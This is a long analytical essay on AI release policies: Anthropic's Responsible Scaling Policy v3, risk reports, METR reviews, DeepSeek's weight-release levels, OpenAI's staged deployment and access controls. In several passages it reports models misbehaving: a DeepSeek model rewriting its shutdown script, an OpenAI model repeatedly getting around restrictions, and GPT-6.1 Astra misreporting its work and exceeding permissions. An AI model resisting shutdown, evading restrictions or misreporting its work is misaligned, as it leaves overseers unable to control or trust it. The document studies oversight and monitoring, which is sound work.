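Version 2.2 of the policy assumed that testers could usually tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that explains the rewrite, they often could not. In biology, the company's models had begun to pass most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model was low-risk. The results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers laboratory questions well may still be little help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Anthropic supported a long trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

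The company had similar trouble with AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the company's two research thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold did not require one. Such a report resembles what engineers call a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two weeks later, Anthropic made such written arguments the basis of its whole policy.

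A demanding threshold also gives a developer a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's post cites a RAND report on the security of model weights, which says that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". If a threshold required that level of security, a developer that declared it crossed would have to stop work, and the staff interpreting an unclear test result would know this. If the threshold instead required disclosure and more safety work, the developer would lose much less by admitting that the model had crossed it. Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining its higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

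By the company's own account, the old rules pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Under those rules, it also applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025, although it was unsure that the model needed them. This shows that a developer can choose caution when in doubt. But the safeguards were affordable, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company would do if caution meant closing a product line.

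The most contested argument concerns a developer that pauses alone. Let $r$ be the risk that its own models add, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the risk from its competitors when it stops. The pause lowers total risk only if

$$\Delta < r.$$

Suppose a careful developer adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and its competitors add 4 in 1,000. If the developer pauses, and customers and researchers move to companies with weaker safeguards, the risk from competitors might rise to 6 in 1,000, which would raise the total from 5 to 6. The logic is sound, but nobody has measured how much a pause would change the risk from competitors. A public pause might lower that risk by embarrassing competitors into caution or persuading a government to act. A company that earns money by continuing also has an obvious reason to overestimate the increase.

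### What version 3 requires

Version 3 separates the measures that Anthropic will pursue whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Its industry recommendations are in a table that matches capability thresholds to the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those recommendations on its own.

This change ended the old policy's best-known commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An amendment in April clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But any company can do that, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to pausing.

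In place of the old requirements, the company publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of non-binding safety goals on which it publicly grades its own progress. Some goals are easier to check than others. One of the more definite ones, set in February, was to build an internal method of finding *jailbreaks*, or ways around a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Other goals, such as "a number of systematic measures" to make Claude behave according to its constitution, are much easier to grade generously.

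The written argument appears in a *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each *threat model*, meaning a specific way models might cause harm, the company must explain how the models' abilities and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. It must also describe any gap between its own protections and those it recommends to the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted and publish their criticism. None of Anthropic's models required such a review in February 2026, but the company had started piloting them.

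Three amendments followed within about three months. Version 3.2 gives new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses part of Anthropic's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces Roadmaps, Risk Reports and separate recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold by the pace at which AI abilities improve, rather than by researchers' productivity; states the freedom to pause |
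| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refines how the company reports on single models between Risk Reports |

Anthropic appears not to have announced another version by mid-November. The newest dated entry on its policy page was its August Risk Report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with an AI system.

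### How the August report reached its conclusion on AI research

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the report assesses four threat models and rates none of them above "low". One is automated research and development, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. Abilities may then improve faster than a company can test them or build safeguards.

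The argument starts from a threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning. The company compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI:

$$A = \frac{\text{progress per year now}}{\text{progress per year at baseline}}.$$

The threshold requires $A$ to reach 2, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline. Zinner explains that the company must use as its baseline the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, because a company could also double its pace by hiring more people or buying more computers. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

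Anthropic then had to estimate $A$. Its best tests of research tasks had saturated, with models scoring too close to the top to be told apart, so it turned to leading indicators. It concluded in the public report that these showed an acceleration of less than 2. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It left the risk rating at "low", though rud.is thought it did so with noticeably less conviction than before. The company kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

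Anthropic's public report said only that the factor was not yet 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is too close to the threshold of 2 to tell reliably whether the company has crossed it. The factor depends on a baseline, which is how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, and nobody can estimate that to within 2 per cent. If a model's score on some benchmark rises by 19.7 points in a year and the baseline is 10 points, $A$ is 1.97. If the baseline is 9.8 points, $A$ is 2.01 and the company has crossed the threshold.

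METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. This is fairly good evidence for Anthropic's general approach, because two groups could disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold and still agree about how dangerous they were, which matters more for a release. But it took a reviewer with access to the private report to discover how close the estimate was.

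METR had been much harder on the first Risk Report, from February. METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account Anthropic's planned changes to the report but repeats both criticisms. A weak survey might have mattered less under a policy of fixed thresholds, but when a written argument justifies the decision, a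 weak step in the argument weakens the decision too.

In the August report, the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company had evidently been relying on a safeguard that was weaker than it believed. Arguments about overall risk are prone to this kind of error because they depend on many claims. If a conclusion requires four independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent. A developer can reduce the problem by arranging safeguards so that the conclusion still holds if any one of them fails, and a good report would list which claims could be false without changing the rating.

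### Marginal risk

A Risk Report may also argue from *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, including from competitors' models. If people can already download a model that gives dangerous help with chemistry, one more model with the same ability may change very little, and withholding it may protect nobody. In symbols, the marginal risk of developer $i$ is

$$m_i = R(\text{all developers}) - R(\text{all except } i),$$

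where $R$ is the total risk when the developers in the brackets have released their models.

Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies on an argument about marginal risk. The extra approval makes sense because a developer can more easily use this argument to justify a release as its competitors become more reckless.

An invented example shows how small additions can build up. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 per cent, and five developers each follow a rule that a release may add at most 0.2 percentage points. If every developer releases one model, the chance rises to 2 per cent. If each releases three models, it rises to

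$$1 + (15 \times 0.2) = 4 \text{ per cent}.$$

All fifteen reports could be accurate. Each developer measured the risk it added to a baseline that included the earlier releases, so none of them had to justify the total risk.

The calculation can go wrong even more badly when the models are substitutes for one another. Suppose an attacker needs only one capable model, so that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent if at least one of the five is available and zero if none is. Each developer's marginal risk is zero given that the other four have released their models, so the five marginal risks add up to zero even though the five releases together created the whole 1 per cent. The first developer to release could not have argued that its model added no risk, but every later one could. A company with the most capable model in some dangerous field should therefore seldom be able to rely on this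 argument.

A fixed baseline, like the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold, avoids both problems. A developer could also address them by reporting both the risk it adds given what others have done and the risk if every developer reasoned the same way. Board approval ensures that senior people have accepted the reasoning, but it provides neither a fixed baseline nor these two figures, and the board sees only one company's share of a problem that several companies produce together.

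### The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary, repeats the claim and refers to the company's share prospectus. The news appears to come from an amendment to that prospectus that Anthropic had filed eight days earlier.

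Zinner traces the wording through three versions. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

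The policy allows for this, because Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling. The alternative test, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, was far from being met. The company had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

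Outside evidence supported this. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

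Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence that the November determination depends on. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But the details are commercially sensitive, and he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. This is a reasonable worry, and it may be permanent, because the facts that matter most to an argument about AI research may also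 be the most dangerous to publish.

"Activated" probably suggests too much, because under version 3 meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and further Risk Reports with external review. Some of this was already under way. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

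Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced larger changes in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. This condition applies to use inside the company, where a model can affect AI research before any customer has seen it.

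The dates rule out the threshold as the cause of the delay in training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that the prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a decision to put off that training by more than a month. Anthropic made the determination two weeks after that filing. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The 14-day rule fits the research threshold more closely, though the press accounts do not show that the determination caused it.

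### Broken promises and flexible ones

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, has two complaints about version 3. The first, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that it broke promises many people had relied on when they made important decisions. Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document, and that it chose to admit the difficulty before its models reached the higher levels. This is a fair defence against a charge of concealment but a weaker defence of the change, because the old commitment was valuable only if it would still bind the company when keeping it became difficult. Anthropic dropped the commitment two weeks after writing that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

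Mowshowitz's second complaint is about flexibility, which he sees as the design principle of the new policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that any leading developer will change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the developer to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it falls short. He would still like companies to honour thresholds when they think a crossing should not count, since a commitment adds nothing if the company can override it with its own judgement.

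Supporters of written arguments can answer that his prediction describes sensible conduct. Stopping work when a model crosses a threshold harmlessly wastes money and makes people take the next warning less seriously. The events of 2026 fit the prediction only in part. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better tracks the danger it has in mind. It publishes a marked-up copy of each amendment, which is close to the change log that Stelling and colleagues recommended, but these copies cannot show whether a model was about to cross the old threshold. In November, however, the company declared a threshold met when it could have waited for firmer evidence. This supports the argument that companies will admit more when admissions have milder consequences, but it also supports Mowshowitz, because the admission committed Anthropic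 to very little.

Other critics object to who writes the argument. The day before Anthropic's share sale, which raised about $81 billion, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that AI which builds itself was its competitive advantage. More than 1,000 people signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, led by the Center for AI Safety and described in its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company in this position has a strong incentive to find its own risks acceptable. Anthropic's main answer is external review. METR's two reviews show that a reviewer can disagree with the company in public, but neither gave METR any power over a release.

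Tech Trenches makes the narrower point that no outsider saw the original start date for the delayed training or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It concedes that the company probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The determination that the research threshold was met also first appeared in the prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may thus have led Anthropic to make a clearer statement than its own policy did, but that law protects investors and does not address how much risk to everyone else is acceptable.

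## The view that access should be limited before a model is withheld

Supporters of limited access want a developer to withhold a model only after looking for a narrower release and finding none that is safe enough. They argue that risk depends on who can use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Withholding a model keeps it from everyone, including the many people who would do no harm with it. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful both to a thief and to the company whose software has the flaws. If the model is withheld, the company has to find them by other means.

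Suppose a developer could release a model in several versions, each with its own users, features and safeguards. If $R_j$ is the residual risk of version $j$ and $T$ is the most risk the developer will accept, refusing every request makes sense only if

$$R_j > T \text{ for every version } j.$$

Testing a model with every tool enabled and access open to anonymous users measures the risk of only one way of deploying it. That risk may be far above $T$ even when the risk of giving access only to fifty verified hospitals is far below it. If the developer withholds the model because of that test, the hospitals lose whatever they would have gained from using it.

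The same reasoning applies to the choice between keeping a model's weights private and publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release, in which rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety decide how open a model should be. It found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. People also disagree about how much harm restricting open models would do. In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration not to restrict Chinese models that anyone can download, arguing that a ban would weaken competition. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Nvidia benefit from open models, which increase demand for their cloud services and chips.

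### What each condition does

Most conditions act on one of the three terms in Srivastava's product for misuse (attempt, success and severity), and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Condition | How it lowers risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Fewer people with bad intentions can make an attempt | Impostors and stolen accounts |
| Disabled features | An attacker has fewer means of succeeding | The attacker may find the missing tool elsewhere |
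| Classifiers | They block dangerous requests or answers | Attackers rephrase their requests, and honest users meet false alarms |
| Usage limits | Each account can make fewer attempts and do less damage | Attackers can divide the work among accounts |
| Small first release | The developer can find faults while few people are exposed | Rare faults seldom appear |
| Expiry date | Permission ends unless someone renews it | Renewal can become routine |
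| Hosted access | The developer can enforce the other conditions and withdraw the model | Customers depend on the developer and must send it their data |

Hosted access, in which the model runs on servers that the developer controls, supports most of the other limits on access. For example, a company can't limit the daily use of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licences.

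Some developers weaken the model itself. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. This change stays in the weights when people download them, unlike a classifier that runs on the company's servers. But a skilled user may be able to train the ability back in.

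A small first release is easy to overrate. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy, lists staged access among its safeguards, and OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of users, the chance that a first release to $N$ users will bring it out at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A release to 1,000 people has about an 86 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in 500, but only a 1 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one user in 100,000. The most serious faults are probably among the rarer ones, so a first month without problems is weak evidence that they are absent.

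If an approval has an expiry date, somebody has to make a case for continuing it, because Srivastava's first rule is that an expired authorisation is no authorisation. Without an expiry date, the approval continues until somebody argues for ending it, perhaps against colleagues whose customers now depend on the product.

### Separate approvals for one model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model under two different sets of safeguards. A capability test with the safeguards off applies equally to both, so it can't justify different terms of access. Evidence about the safeguards, and about the people for whom Anthropic relaxes them, can.

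Offering one model in two versions lets Anthropic relax a condition without training a new model, and restore it if the decision turns out badly. Because the versions have different names, a contract or incident report can also specify which one it covers. However, the more restricted version still has every ability of the less restricted one, so an attacker who defeats its safeguards gains all of them. Dividing the model also did not prevent a government suspension of Fable 5.

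OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, to a small group. Most people who want help with a report or a spreadsheet have no use for those functions, and withholding the model would have denied them all of it because of one ability.

As with Larch's two versions, the two groups of users require different evidence. For the general public, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work. For the small group, it has to show that the members are who they claim to be, have a legitimate use for the functions, and can keep other people from using their accounts.

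Without a published safeguard standard for Critical models, it is hard for outsiders to tell what would lift the restriction, and they cannot predict when access will widen. A developer can generally relax such a condition by admitting more people or by loosening the limits on those already admitted. OpenAI took the second approach with another model, GPT-5.6-cyber, which it made less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers, according to Business Today.

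### DeepSeek's levels for public download

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, owes much of its popularity to publishing its models' weights. According to Inc. Russia, the licence for its January 2025 model, R1, allowed commercial use and modification, so businesses could run it on their own equipment. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on when it will continue to publish weights.

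DeepSeek still favours open release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that publishing weights speeds up research, encourages innovation and lets outsiders inspect how models behave. DeepSeek thinks the decision is usually about which channel to release a model through and under what conditions, and rarely about whether to release it. Its policy therefore requires separate approvals for offering a model through its own website or API and for publishing the weights.

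The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model already available to download and with the world's leading models. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels, described in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

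| Level | The model's ability | Hosted service | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Allowed | Allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the global frontier | Needs a red-line analysis, strict measures against the risks and explicit approval | Also needs a test without guardrails; DeepSeek considers releasing in stages |
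| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Needs a red-line analysis and its own approval | Not allowed unless DeepSeek shows, and records internally, a sufficient safety margin |

A *red line* marks a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between that line and the residual risk. According to Inc. Russia, an internal ethics committee gives approval at L2, and a model is placed at L3 if it reaches the frontier in even one dangerous area. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It may still offer the model on its own servers.

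Sorting by area is sensible because an overall score would hide a model's unusual skill at one dangerous task. A model can have such a skill and still do badly in general rankings, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out.

DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks, published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters active and 40 per cent of the time without them. A developer that tested only the hosted service would have underestimated the rate for a downloaded copy by a factor of more than three.

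The levels have a serious weakness because they shift when other companies release models. Suppose that on some test of hacking ability the strongest downloadable model scores 60, the best model in the world scores 80, and DeepSeek trains one that scores 82. The new model is at L3. A year later, another company has released a downloadable model that scores 85, and the best model in the world scores 95. DeepSeek's model is now at L1, so the company can publish it without a red-line analysis, although the model can do as much damage as before.

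DeepSeek could defend this as reasoning about marginal risk, because by then an attacker could download something better. But the rule will work badly if the first company to publish was careless. A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's biology threshold, would avoid this problem.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which reportedly matched the most advanced American models and sometimes outperformed them. It may therefore be realistic to expect the strongest downloadable model to match the frontier in a dangerous area, which would leave no models at L2 in that area. A model slightly weaker than the best in the world would then be at L1, and the policy would exempt it from the closer examination it requires of L2 models.

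The test for L3 also leaves a great deal to DeepSeek's discretion. The company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning, and it only has to record the safety margin internally. Past practice gives some reason to doubt that outsiders will see the evidence. The Bulgarian report cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

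DeepSeek, which built its business on open weights, now has a policy describing circumstances in which it would withhold them. The company did not name any model it would withhold, so it is too early to know how strictly it will apply the policy.

### OpenAI's three stages

A developer can also give a model more access in steps. In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in a model's development and said a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

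1. In the *research* stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are environments isolated from other systems. The company is least certain at this point whether the model will behave as intended, so it relies mainly on confinement and monitoring. Frontier models train without live access to the internet.
2. In *internal deployment*, employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to more of the internet, to the company's messages and code, and to internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's own behaviour, on system-level controls and on monitoring in real time.
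3. In *external deployment*, people and organisations outside the company can use the model.

OpenAI looks for different evidence at different stages. To test confinement, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents it has isolated them from. To decide whether a model can have more access, it looks for evidence of aligned behaviour and evaluates *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes down the plan.

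At every stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it would have. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations under its framework, may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not commit OpenAI to sending every decision to either body. OpenAI accepts that the new requirements slow its releases.

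A developer can also move a model back to an earlier stage of deployment. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal deployment of an experimental model, built to work alone for long periods, after the model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. The company fixed the weaknesses it had exploited and then resumed internal deployment on a limited scale. Supporters of limited access want this sort of decision, since OpenAI kept the model but gave it less freedom than before.

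The case also shows the limits of placing conditions on users. OpenAI's employees are about as well vetted as any users could be, but the danger came from the model. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly misreported its work and exceeded what users had permitted. Those failings also came from the model, so offering it only to verified customers would have done little to correct them. Narrower permissions for the model might have helped, but they would have reduced the independence that OpenAI wanted to sell.

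If a model may misbehave even when its users are honest, being able to stop it quickly matters more. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

### Limits that leave the danger in place

Srivastava's fifth rule, which the refund agent's pilot had to satisfy, is meant for releases that are smaller but no safer. It requires every restricted release to state its scope, exposure limit, duration and population. Where severe or irreversible harm remains possible, these limits cannot replace a tested control outside the model.

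Misuse shows the need for the rule most clearly. Suppose a developer switches on a dangerous feature for 5 per cent of accounts, chosen at random. An attacker who opens 20 accounts has a chance of

$$1-0.95^{20} = 64 \text{ per cent}$$

of getting the feature on at least one of them. The percentage would reduce harm from accidents, which happen to users more or less at random, but a determined attacker can simply keep opening accounts.

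Supporters of limited access can accept this, because most of the conditions they recommend do more than limit the number of users. Disabling a feature blocks a pathway if the attacker cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Capping payment size also blocks one if the server enforces the cap. Srivastava's rule also applies only to the most serious harms, and for lesser harms a small release remains a reasonable way to learn.

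It is less clear whether vetting satisfies the rule. An identity check operates outside the model, but Srivastava gives credit only to controls that someone has tested. R-BED grades controls in four steps: the control exists, someone has reviewed its design, someone has measured its effect in tests, and an independent party has verified the measurement. For the most serious harms, a control must reach the third step. A developer could meet this standard by hiring people to apply under false identities. By the calculation used for Larch, turning away 29 impostors in a row would put their success rate under 10 per cent. Such a test would be cheap compared with training a frontier model.

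Safeguards can also fail after a developer has approved them. Developers usually guard against this by using several, but how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Srivastava gives the example of two controls, one that fails 10 per cent of the time and one that fails 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 2 per cent of the time. If every attack that defeats the stronger control also defeats the weaker one, both fail 10 per cent of the time, and the weaker control adds nothing.

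Even a successful test can leave a safeguard's effect uncertain. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, a failure leads to harm in 12 of 40 trials without the safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. Based on the raw rates, the safeguard appears to remove about 96 per cent of the harm, but a conservative estimate that allows for chance in both groups is that 41 per cent remains.

Searching for a narrower release can also let an unsafe version pass by luck, if the developer keeps proposing versions until one passes. If ten unsafe versions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing their tests, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for later ones.

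A developer can withdraw a hosted model if its safeguards fail, which is the usual reply to worries about such failures and an advantage over publishing the weights. But withdrawal helps only once someone has noticed the failure, which took eleven months with Anthropic's faulty classifier. It also doesn't take back what users have already learned from the model.

### Who gets in

Vetting can turn away honest applicants or admit harmful ones, and reducing one mistake generally increases the other. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a powerful version of a model, and 10 of them mean harm. A moderate check admits 95 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the harmful ones. A stricter check admits 70 per cent of the honest applicants and 1 per cent of the harmful ones.

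| | Honest applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Harmful applicants admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate check | about 940 | about 50 | 0.5 |
| Strict check | 693 | 297 | 0.1 |

The strict check turns away almost 250 more honest people to keep out, on average, less than half of one harmful person. That may be worth doing if one attacker could cause a catastrophe, but it is clearly excessive if the worst outcome is a stolen password.

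Vetting is likely to turn away some kinds of honest applicants more often than others. A large security company has registration papers, a legal department and probably an existing contract with the developer. An independent researcher, a small hospital or a university in a poorer country may have none of these, even though they may have the weakest defences and need the most help. Vetting also gives the developer power over who can compete, since access to the strongest model gives a firm an advantage.

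Supporters can correctly answer that a general refusal would leave all 990 honest applicants with nothing, but that does not excuse a careless procedure. A developer could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses, offer an appeal, and let professional bodies vouch for people who lack the usual documents. It could also offer an intermediate version with fewer dangerous functions to applicants whose identity it can confirm but whose purpose it cannot.

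Accounts can also be stolen from approved users. Suppose a developer admits 500 firms and each gives accounts to 20 employees, for a total of 10,000 accounts. If each account has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 63 per cent. A developer that approves such a programme should therefore expect an occasional theft and ask what the thief could do with the account. Logging helps the developer notice a theft sooner, and usage limits reduce what the thief can do in the meantime.

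### Weights that nobody can recall

None of this helps once the weights are public, which is why Larch's developer did not release them. The file keeps working even after its licence expires. This is the hardest objection for supporters of graded access to answer, because the last step, releasing the weights, cannot be undone.

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025 after delaying the release for more safety tests. To estimate what an attacker could do with the model, the company retrained it to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and went ahead with the release.

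Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions have since appeared, which are copies altered to no longer refuse requests. These copies show that a developer should treat a published model's refusals as temporary. They do not show that the decision was wrong, because OpenAI had accounted for such changes by testing a version trained for harm instead of relying on the refusals.

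Transformer criticizes the standard of comparison more strongly. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against existing models, under an internal framework and without outside oversight, and that standard shifts as new models appear. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's careful decision may therefore have had little effect on what attackers could obtain, which is a reason to favor shared rules over caution by a single developer.

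DeepSeek's policy mentions releasing weights in stages as a possible compromise for models at L2. If the company began with a few institutions, it could learn from their tests before deciding on a public download. But each institution would hold a complete copy. If there were 20, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of its copy leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 per cent. A developer should therefore give weights even to the first institutions only if it could tolerate the model becoming public. A staged release may still delay public access by several months, which would be valuable if software companies used the time to repair the flaws that the model can find.

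## The view that an outside body should approve releases

Fixed thresholds, written arguments and limited access all leave the final decision with the developer. Some people would give it to a government agency or government-licensed testers because they think a company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its own evidence. The United States has not set up such a body, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. Later that month, the government began approving the first customers for a new OpenAI model one at a time.

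### Why a developer should not decide alone

A developer can be honest, estimate the danger correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer 2 billion dollars and be worth another 3 billion to users, but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing 10 trillion. If the developer is worth 1 trillion, the expected gains, in billions of dollars, are

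$$\text{developer: } 2 - \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000} = 1, \qquad \text{society: } 2 + 3 - \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000} = -5.$$

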